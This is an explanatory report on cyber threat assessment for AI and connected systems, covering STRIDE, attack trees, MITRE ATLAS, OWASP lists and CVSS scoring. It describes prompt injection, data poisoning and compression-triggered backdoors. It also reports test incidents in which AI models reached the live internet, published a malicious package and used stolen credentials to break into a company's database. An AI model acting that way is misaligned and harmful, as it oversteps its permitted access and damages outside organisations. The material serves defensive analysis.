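# Cyber threat assessment of AI and connected systems, and its use in AI safety regulation

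## What a cyber threat assessment is, and what AI safety rules are for

A cyber threat assessment is a reasoned account of who might attack a computer system or something it controls, how they would do it, how likely an attack is, and what harm it would cause. Governments use these assessments to decide what to protect and what to regulate. Companies use them before they buy a system, connect it to another or switch it on. The method developed around office networks, payroll systems and industrial plant. It has recently become part of AI regulation because AI models can now find and exploit weaknesses in other software, and lawmakers want to know which models are dangerous enough to need checking.

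The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a standard American handbook. When NIST published the guide, it said a classic assessment covers threats, vulnerabilities, the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability, and the impact if it does. NIST warns that assessments are often not "precise instruments of measurement", that they depend on the skill of the people who make them, and that they go out of date as systems and attackers change.

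### The basic terms

A supermarket freezer that staff can adjust over the internet illustrates most of the vocabulary. A threat is an actor or event that could harm a system by compromising its confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as someone who wants to spoil the food. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as an unchanged factory password. A hazard is a condition in which a system could cause harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. If the freezer can warm up without sounding an alarm, that is a hazard, because customers may fall ill after a break-in or a compressor failure. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a rare break-in to a freezer that holds a hospital's vaccines can be a greater risk than frequent break-ins to one that holds a few bags of peas.

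The meaning of "threat" varies. NIST counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as sources of threats, along with hostile attacks. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes writers on AI for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although safety engineers and security specialists mean different things by them. Khlaaf describes safety work as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security work as protecting the system from outside harm.

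NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack then does harm, both within a stated period. For a human attacker, the estimate rests on intent, capability and choice of target. Unlike a flood, an attacker can change all of these in response to the defence, which complicates the estimate. A thief who meets a good lock, for example, may wait, bring better tools or try the shop next door.

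American law defines the three security properties, and NIST reproduces the definitions in its glossary. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information; a stranger who reads a patient's notes at a clinic breaks it. Integrity means nobody improperly changes or destroys information; someone who tampers with the dose in those notes breaks it. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. If the clinic's computers are down when the patient arrives, availability has failed, even if every record is private and correct.

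### Why connection matters

A computer with no outside network connection is harder to attack, and NIST gives this isolation as an example of a condition that lowers the likelihood of harm. Connecting equipment to a network removes that protection, often from equipment designed to rely on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber threats, found in its 2026 annual report that the energy sector still runs many old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

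The freezer example comes from a real attack. Early on 12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and one chain lost tens of millions of euros in a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). The manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer receives security updates, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Two days after the attack, the "who" of the assessment was still unknown. A former operations director of the French cybersecurity agency thought the culprit could be anyone from a state-sponsored group to a disgruntled student.

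Many of the vulnerabilities in connected cars lie outside the vehicle. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, confirmed 649 exploitable vulnerabilities, most of them from eight competitions in which teams attacked 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. The largest share, 37.8%, was in the cloud platform, the manufacturer's servers that the car and its phone app connect to. New Atlas' *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* describes a Swedish study of 413 published vulnerabilities that also placed more than a third in websites, apps and cloud services, nearly three times the proportion in earlier research. A flaw in a server can expose a whole fleet. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*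 reports that in early 2026 two researchers found they could unlock and start any connected car from two manufacturers across several countries. The manufacturers quickly fixed the flaws.

Attackers who reach the machinery do not always cause the harm they want. On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the attackers' destructive program. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power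 plant.

Equipment such as freezer controllers and substations belongs in an assessment of AI, even though it isn't AI, because AI makes its weaknesses easier to find and because companies are now connecting AI to the same networks. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicts a growing threat to poorly secured operational technology, the computers that run machinery. It also counts AI's connections to that technology as additional ways for attackers to get in.

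### AI as target, tool and actor

An AI model can appear in a threat assessment as the target, the attacker's tool, or an agent that does the damage itself.

When an AI system is the target, the model is seldom the only way in. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States treat the model as one component in a larger system of sensors, data stores and other software, any of which an attacker might use. They also argue that attackers' aims are changing. Instead of stealing files or taking over more machines, an intruder may want to make an AI system slow, inaccurate or so prone to false alarms that its output is useless. The supply of models is another weak point. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.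 A model that reads emails or web pages is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material for the model to follow. The NCSC judged in 2025 that attackers could already use this technique to get from an AI system into the wider systems around it.

AI as a tool mostly makes familiar attacks cheaper. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who ran a widespread campaign in February 2026 using several commercial AI services. The victims' devices had weak passwords and no second login check. In November the NCSC reported a significant rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, AI models that take actions through software tools, often in many steps without a person. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra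 aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the attacks exploited no new vulnerabilities but were faster and more persistent, at low cost.

AI as the actor is the newest case, and existing frameworks cover it least. The preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile that NIST released in December 2025 has three focus areas: securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. None is specifically about an agent that breaks into something nobody asked it to attack. By summer 2026 there were several examples. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's infrastructure during testing, and Anthropic then found that three of its own had compromised three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

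In each of the four incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulated exercise with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a cut-off network would have prevented all four, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet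 access and the model took unauthorised actions there.

The usual terms are hard to apply to such a case. From the security company's point of view, the model was a threat like any other intruder, but for Anthropic it was a hazard, a system of its own that could cause harm without an attacker. The usual questions about intent and choice of target are also hard to apply, since no person had set out to rob that company.

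### Who assesses, and who makes the rules

Security agencies make the broadest assessments. The NCSC combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Its counterparts include ENISA in the European Union and the National Security Agency and CISA in the United States. Operators, the companies that run the freezers or the power plants, assess their own equipment. AI developers test their own models, as do outside evaluators such as the AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that is investigating the four Anthropic incidents. Outside investigations can help uncover incidents that developers miss. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts missed the fourth incident, which came to light while staff were assembling material for METR.

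Legislatures and the regulators they appoint, rather than the bodies that assess threats, usually have the power to make rules. In Britain, the NCSC leads the defence against cyber threats, while the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was going through the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Jarnecki, commenting for the London defence institute RUSI, wrote that the NCSC's annual review is not, and should not be, a place to announce policy. GAO likewise gives Congress 16 policy options and leaves the choice to others. NIST is an intermediate case because its guide helps federal agencies meet legal requirements, but private companies are free to ignore it.

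The separation lets assessors describe a danger without having to defend a policy. But it also means that someone has to work out what their assessments imply for individual AI models. For example, the NCSC now considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. A minister can act on that forecast, but an AI developer cannot tell from it whether a particular model is fit to release.

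AI safety rules differ from place to place, but in outline they require the developer of a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, to work out what serious harm the model could do, test for it, put safeguards in place and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Usually the developer must also protect the model from theft and tampering and report serious incidents. One of the harms covered is helping someone carry out a cyberattack, so the assessment includes evidence about cyber threats. The developer must show that the model is safe, not only that it works as intended. Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A rule that the car must move into the correct lane before a turn describes its function, whereas a rule that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply is about safety.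 A car can be assessed for particular roads and weather, but a general-purpose model has no such limits on its use, which Khlaaf regards as the main obstacle to assessing one.

### The evidence

Five kinds of evidence can support a claim about cyber threats, and each has limits. Threat modelling, or working out from a system's design how someone could attack it, can reveal a way into a freezer controller before anyone uses it, but not whether anyone will. Scores and risk models rank a long list of weaknesses, though a number may look more certain than the judgement behind it. Controlled tests establish what an attacker or an AI model can do under set conditions, but not how often it happens outside them. For generative AI, GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for measuring offensive or defensive ability.

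Recorded attacks show what is possible in practice, but the public record is incomplete and slow to appear. The public learned of the attack on the second Polish plant about eight months after it happened. Agencies can fill some of the gaps with secret intelligence, but because it is secret, outsiders can seldom check how the agencies reached their judgements.

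## Finding threats by structured analysis

Analysts can begin threat modelling as soon as a rough design exists, while the designers can still change it. The best-known method is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. Microsoft was using it routinely on all its products when Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested it in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*.

An imaginary supermarket chain shows how the method works. The chain installs an AI agent to run its refrigeration. Suppliers email the agent about deliveries, such as a late lorry or a new ice cream that has to stay colder than the old one. The agent reads the emails, looks up the safe temperature for each product and sets the freezers in every store.

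### Drawing the system

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or organisations outside the system, here the suppliers and the store managers. Processes act on data, and here they are the agent and the controller software that runs the compressors. Data stores hold information, here a table of safe temperatures and a log of readings. Data flows connect the other elements. Emails go from suppliers to the agent, safe temperatures from the table to the agent, settings from the agent to the controllers, and readings from the controllers to the log, where the store managers can see them.

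Next the analyst marks the trust boundaries, the lines where information passes from people or machines outside the chain's control to ones within it, or from a less protected network to a more protected one. One boundary runs between the suppliers and the agent, because anyone can send an email. Another runs between the agent and the controllers in the stores. Most of the chain's new problems arise because the agent acts on what it reads, so a supplier's email that crosses only the first boundary can have effects beyond the second.

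The analyst also writes down assumptions, which determine which threats stay on the list. If the chain assumes that its email service rejects forged senders, forged emails drop out of the analysis. A wrong assumption can remove a real threat without anyone noticing. The four Anthropic incidents began with such an assumption about the internet connection.

### Asking the six questions

STRIDE is named after the initials of six categories of threat. For each category, the analyst asks whether an attacker could carry out that kind of threat against a given part of the diagram.

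| Category | Question | Example from the supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can someone pose as a legitimate user or program? | A stranger writes as a supplier and gives a false storage temperature. |
| Tampering | Can someone improperly change data or software? | An intruder raises the figures in the table of safe temperatures. |
| Repudiation | Can someone deny having done something? | After a batch spoils, a supplier denies sending the email that the agent acted on, and the chain can't prove otherwise. |
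| Information disclosure | Can someone see private information? | The agent answers one supplier's email with details of a rival's deliveries. |
| Denial of service | Can someone make the system unavailable? | A flood of emails stops the agent from cooling a store before a delivery arrives. |
| Elevation of privilege | Can someone gain powers they should not have? | Instructions hidden in an email lead the agent to change settings that no supplier may touch. |

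Not every question applies to every element of the diagram. In the version Scandariato and colleagues describe, the analyst asks two questions about each external entity, on spoofing and repudiation. Each data flow and data store gets three, on tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and each process gets all six. The chain's diagram has two external entities, two processes, two data stores and five data flows, so the analyst has 4 + 12 + 6 + 15 = 37 questions to answer, and any of them may produce several threats or none. Analysts often start with the elements on either side of a trust boundary. An early Microsoft tool generated the threats automatically, but the list was so long that users had to prune it by hand. Its successor supplied only the categories, and analysts had to identify the threats themselves.

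Prompt injection, in the last row of the table, fits the scheme awkwardly. The sender may be a real supplier who is authorised to send email, and nobody has broken into anything, but the system follows text in the email as a command instead of treating it as information. An analyst could reasonably file this under tampering instead, but the choice of category matters less than whether the analysis considers the threat at all.

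### Building an attack tree

An attack tree shows how threats combine, whereas a list treats them one at a time. The attacker's goal is at the top, with the ways to reach it underneath and the steps each way requires below those. Branches can be alternatives, where the attacker needs only one, or joint requirements, where the attacker needs them all.

Suppose the goal is to spoil food in many stores at once. The attacker has to warm the freezers and keep staff from noticing until the food has spoiled. The attacker can warm the freezers in three ways: by misleading the agent with an email, changing the table of safe temperatures, or taking over the controllers directly, as attackers did in French supermarkets in October. To delay discovery, the attacker could silence the alarms, falsify the log or attack at night.

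The tree helps the chain decide where to spend money. A filter that catches suspicious emails blocks one of the three ways to warm the freezers. A fixed limit in the controller that rejects dangerously high settings blocks two, but it may not stop an attacker who has taken over the controller. A separate thermometer that rings a manager's phone, with no connection to the agent or the controllers, works against all three because the attacker can no longer count on staff not noticing.

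Analysts don't have to draw every tree from scratch, because the standard book on STRIDE has 12 trees of template threats, some of which lead into one another. Analysts can also use the same reasoning after an incident. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit research organisation, mapped the steps of attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and looked for choke points, the techniques that attackers depend on.

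### What AI adds to the diagram

So far the agent has been a single box, but it contains parts that an ordinary office program doesn't have. These parts enlarge the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could reach a system. Smith and Ingram divide the threats to AI systems among five components: learned models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware.

An attacker can target the agent through its training data. If the chain trains its agent further on several years of its own emails and temperature records, someone who can slip false records into that collection can poison it, so that the agent learns a hidden response to a particular trigger. Smith and Ingram describe an experiment in which a model recognised road signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. The trigger for the chain's agent might be a product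 code. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since the testers would have to happen upon the right code.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. A thief can copy them, and an intruder can alter them. If the chain wants to run the model on small computers in its shops, engineers make it fit by storing the weights less precisely. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model so that this compression triggers the bad behaviour. The model could therefore pass every test at head office and then misbehave in the shops.

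Prompts, the text a model receives, are hard to police because a language model processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input. What an attacker gains from a successful prompt injection depends on the agent's tools. If the agent can only suggest a freezer temperature to a manager, the attacker can only make it give a bad suggestion, but if it can set the temperature in hundreds of stores, the attacker can warm the freezers in all of them. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data through the documents the assistant consulted.

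Finally, few supermarket chains build their own models. They download one, along with the software that runs it, and with them any malicious code that someone else has added. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular set of AI tools. Installation programs chose the fake package over the real one, and it collected usernames and private files. The malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in early 2024 exploited a weakness in a common file format. Other models were still exploiting it a year later. Smith and Ingram attribute this partly to developers caring more about performance than security.

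These additions can distract an analyst from simpler dangers. Academic papers on attacking AI describe many mathematical methods for finding tiny input changes that fool a model. But Smith and Ingram argue that attackers who already have access to the network will often find an ordinary intrusion more practical, so the chain should probably worry first about someone stealing an administrator's password.

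The agent itself could also be the attacker. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth among the most cost-effective work. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell security tests or monitoring for AI. For the chain, the analyst would have to ask what the agent could do with its access if nobody had misled it. STRIDE's categories still help with that question, but the usual assumption that the attacker is an outsider trying to get in does not.

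### Using shared catalogues

An analyst working alone will list the threats that come to mind. Shared catalogues add what other people have seen or tried, and they differ mainly in where their entries come from.

MITRE's ATT&CK covers intrusions into ordinary computer systems, mobile phones and industrial equipment. It is based on real-world observations of attackers (Harris, 2025, *MITRE Reveals “Detection Overhaul” In ATT&CK v18*). It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or stealing passwords, and techniques, which are the ways to achieve them. The current edition, version 20, was released on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques for business networks, and new entries include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Freezer controllers belong with industrial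 equipment, and that part of ATT&CK draws on only 10 attack campaigns, compared with 57 for business networks.

MITRE launched ATLAS with Microsoft in 2020 as a counterpart to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. MITRE (2023) includes realistic demonstrations by security teams as well as real attacks, so ATLAS has broader sources than ATT&CK. One real attack, on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, led to losses of more than $77 million. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE (2026) links 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics to equivalents in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack tailored to it.

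The catalogue grew from 66 main techniques in September 2025 to 101 by August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates it monthly and that contributors to the latest phase of work included banks, security firms and Microsoft. An analysis of the chain's agent done last year would have missed many of the techniques now listed.

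ATLAS also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that a real attacker has used it against an AI system. The labels don't measure how difficult or common a technique is. Reading academic journals to learn about a victim's AI is easy but is labeled only "feasible", and a single documented attack is enough to make a technique "realized".

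*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, defines terms for attacks and classifies them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This edition added material on AI agents and supply chains. The chain can use the taxonomy to distinguish two threats that look alike to shop staff. An attacker who poisons the agent's training data has to act before the chain installs the agent, while one who sends a misleading email can act on any day afterwards. The taxonomy takes its terms from the research literature, where a search in July 2024 found more than 11,000 papers since 2021, according to a NIST presentation. Because the entries come from research, an attack's inclusion is not evidence that anyone has carried it out outside a laboratory.

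The lists from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, are much shorter and are ranked. OWASP published its current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (LLM means large language model) in August 2026. Hundreds of experts contributed, and OWASP (2026) tested their ranking against thousands of real incidents for the first time. The experts ranked prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Supply chain risks and the poisoning of data and models come next, according to SC Media.

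The experts' judgement and the incident data differed most strikingly on prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the experts had overestimated the danger, and the public incidents are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. OWASP advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what the model can then do, which is sound advice in either case. The fixed temperature limit in the freezer controller is a defence of this type.

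OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. Its entries include hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, poisoning its memory, and failures that spread from one automated system to the next. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that the risks are not theoretical, but it gives a specific example for only six of the ten. It gives none for spreading failures, which would matter a great deal to a chain with one agent and hundreds of stores. The final entry, "rogue agents", covers agents that act on their own against their owners' wishes. This can happen without an attacker, so it is a hazard as well as a possible result of an attack.

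None of the catalogues covers everything. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compared ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists on seven points and found gaps in all of them. They gave only Cisco's own framework full marks on every point. They also marked ATLAS as having no coverage of tools or multi-agent systems, although three months earlier MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents through their tools. The comparison is still a good reason not to rely on a single catalogue.

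### How complete the lists are

Threat modelling is systematic, but few researchers have measured how many threats it misses, and their results are not reassuring. Scandariato and colleagues asked 57 master's students to apply STRIDE. Most worked in teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers, with about 50 pages of documentation. The students found the method easy to learn but slow, and they overlooked many threats. Professionals might do better, although they tend to have less time and worse documentation.

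The choice of method affects what people find. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed 15 professionals at two automotive organisations. Some used STRIDE, which leaves prioritisation until the end, and others used a variant that considers risk from the start. Those who started with risk found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks would work. The STRIDE users found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. With so few participants, some of the difference may come from the people rather than the methods. Even so, two competent teams could give the supermarket chain quite different lists, and the chain could not easily tell what either had left out.

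Smaller changes to the method have less certain effects. One variant of STRIDE applies the questions to each interaction between two elements instead of to each element alone. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), in an earlier experiment the choice of variant significantly affected the share of real threats that people found, but not their speed or the share of their answers that were correct.

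All these results depend on how researchers decide what a complete list would contain. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) points out that most studies compare a threat model with human judgement, such as the opinion of an expert panel. If the experts have the same blind spot as the analyst, the comparison won't reveal it. A stricter test would check whether a threat model of software with known weaknesses points to those weaknesses. Researchers already test code-scanning tools this way, but they have not done so systematically for the analysis of designs.

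AI models can help draw up lists of threats, but results so far are mixed. Experts who tried *Auspex* (2025), an AI assistant for threat modelling, mostly agreed that its scenarios were clear and realistic, though a realistic list can still leave out an important attack. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. Much stronger models have since replaced them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that some models invented categories or references, or gave a label and then contradicted it in the explanation. A person would still have to check the models' output.

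Even a perfect list of threats would not show how often each one occurs. The chain's analysis lists both the forged email and the poisoned training data as possibilities. Anyone with an email account can attempt the first in a few minutes, while the second requires access to the company's records before the agent goes into service. STRIDE gives the chain a reason to consider both, but if it can deal with only one this year, it needs a way to rank them.

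## Ranking threats by scores and probabilities

The analysis of the supermarket chain produced a list of threats in no particular order. A common way to rank such a list is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The analyst decides how likely and how severe each threat is, and the cell where the two meet gives the level of risk. The grid in NIST's guide has five levels on each axis, from very low to very high. In that grid, an almost certain event that does very little damage counts as a very low risk, and a very unlikely event that does enormous damage counts as a low one.

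### Faults of the risk matrix

A matrix is quick to fill in and easy to explain to a board of directors, but each level covers a wide range. In one example, Khlaaf rates the likelihood of a language model producing biased text as "occasional", which on that scale means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Two hazards with that rating could differ almost a hundredfold in likelihood.

Wide levels can also put threats in the wrong order. Suppose a company rates a threat as unlikely if its chance of happening in a year is below 10%, and as minor if the loss would be below £1m. A threat with a 9% chance of causing a £900,000 loss is unlikely and minor, so it goes in the lowest cell. A threat with an 11% chance of causing a £50,000 loss is likely and minor, so it ranks higher, even though its average yearly loss is £5,500 and the first threat's is £81,000.

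*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, contains such a reversal. It uses OWASP's Risk Rating, which scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 9. One attack scores 5.8 on both, and another scores 4.8 for likelihood and 6.8 for impact. The first has the higher overall score, 33.1 against 32.1, but is rated a medium risk, while the second is rated high because its impact score falls in the top band.

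Many analysts number the levels of a matrix and multiply them, which creates false precision. A threat that scores 4 × 3 = 12 looks worse than one that scores 5 × 2 = 10, but the numbers are assigned rather than measured, and a likelihood rated 4 need not be twice as high as one rated 2. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) adds that such ratings depend heavily on who makes them and are too coarse to show small gains in AI capabilities.

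### Four ways to score a vulnerability

For individual software flaws, security teams have more specialised methods, and each answers a different question.

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How easy is the flaw to exploit, and how much damage could that do? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | How likely is it that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days? | A probability |
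| CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities | Have attackers already used the flaw? | Listed or not listed |
| SSVC | What should the owner of the software do? | A decision on how urgently to act |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the most familiar way to score vulnerabilities. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, tells its staff that CVSS measures severity and gives an incomplete picture of risk. Companies often treat the scores as a measure of risk, though FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, advises against this. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) adds part of what is missing by estimating the chance that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability.

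CVSS and EPSS can rank the same flaw very differently. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could have let an outsider obtain private information. Its CVSS severity score is 9.3, or "critical", but EPSS puts the chance of an attempt within 30 days at about 0.5%, lower than for most known flaws. A team that ranks flaws by severity would start with this one, but might not reach it for months if it ranked them by likelihood instead. The low probability needs some caution, because attempts against a service that runs on Microsoft's own computers may leave no trace that outsiders can count.

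CISA's list gives firmer evidence, because a flaw is added only after someone has exploited it. But undetected attackers may still be using a flaw missing from the list. Instead of a score, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to the next. In CISA's version, the questions include whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. The decision also depends on what the software is used for, so a hospital and a games company running the same program can reach different decisions.

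### Working out one CVSS score

In June 2025 Microsoft published another Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, which let an outsider extract information by prompt injection. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the answers Microsoft chose for it. An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. CVSS turns these answers into the numbers 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* (NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs) multiplies them to get a figure for exploitability:

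8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Next comes the damage. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality as high (0.56), the loss of integrity as low (0.22) and the loss of availability as none (0). The formula combines them:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.657

Microsoft also judged that the "scope" changed, which means that the attack could harm something beyond the faulty component itself. In that case the impact is:

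7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.657 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72

The final score is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact, which comes to 9.3 after rounding up.

NVD scored the same flaw at 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Its analysts agreed with Microsoft about how easy the attack was but judged that the scope did not change and integrity was not affected, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from the scope, because changing that answer alone would raise NVD's score to 8.6. A Spanish company that checks *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, will see Microsoft's 9.3 and the label "critical" instead of NVD's "high".

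CISA made a third assessment, using SSVC. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA found no exploitation, thought that an attacker could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as "total". Microsoft had rated the effect on integrity as low and on availability as none. All three assessed the same flaw, and the formula is exact, so the differences come entirely from judgements about what an attacker could do with an AI assistant.

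### Why the scores suit AI poorly

CVSS was designed for flaws that expose data, corrupt it or stop a service. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its own rules, may produce instructions for a crime without doing any of these. If an analyst rates all three kinds of damage as "none", the CVSS formula returns zero, however dangerous the instructions are.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which applies CVSS to an AI system for healthcare, reports that CVSS cannot represent attacks that run up a huge computing bill or trap an agent in an endless loop of tool use. Analysts have to pick the nearest available answers, so quite different attacks end up with similar scores. According to *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes its own composite score, CVSS also does not account for how an AI system's weaknesses can change over time.

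Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well existing methods distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, and scored them with CVSS, SSVC, OWASP's Risk Rating and an older Microsoft method called DREAD. The scores varied little between attacks, especially on factors with a fixed set of answers, such as those in CVSS.

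However, the scores came from three AI models, whose answers the researchers averaged and then checked. Averaging tends to reduce variation. In a trial on nine ordinary software flaws, the models' CVSS answers fully matched the official ones for seven, but their SSVC answers fully matched for only one. The study therefore supports the complaint about CVSS better than the one about SSVC.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from CVSS and adds a score for features that make an AI agent more dangerous, such as how independently it acts, what tools it can use and whether it remembers earlier sessions. Under CVSS alone, the same prompt injection flaw might get the same score in an assistant that drafts letters and in one that pays invoices. AIVSS is meant to score them differently, although someone still has to judge how independently each assistant acts.

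### Rating attacks on a home assistant

Another approach is to rate whole attacks instead of single flaws. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) did this in *Invitation Is All You Need!* for Google's Gemini assistants, which can read a user's email and calendar and control devices at home. They adapted the threat analysis and risk assessment method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The attacks, which they demonstrated on their own accounts, were all prompt injections placed in an email, calendar invitation or shared document. The injections took effect after the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

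The researchers rated each threat's impact on money, daily life, safety and privacy, and used the worst of the four ratings as the overall impact. Opening the windows of someone's flat causes no financial loss, but they rated it severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because someone could photograph the person inside. The overall impact was therefore critical.

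Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Suppose an attack requires no equipment beyond a laptop (3), ordinary hacking skills (2), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2), and can happen at any time (3). The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". On the researchers' matrix, a very likely attack with a critical impact is a critical risk.

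Four of the 14 attacks were critical: opening the windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, and a worm that would spread through victims' contacts. Two were very high, four high, three medium and one low. Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats were high or worse, although ten out of 14 is 71%.

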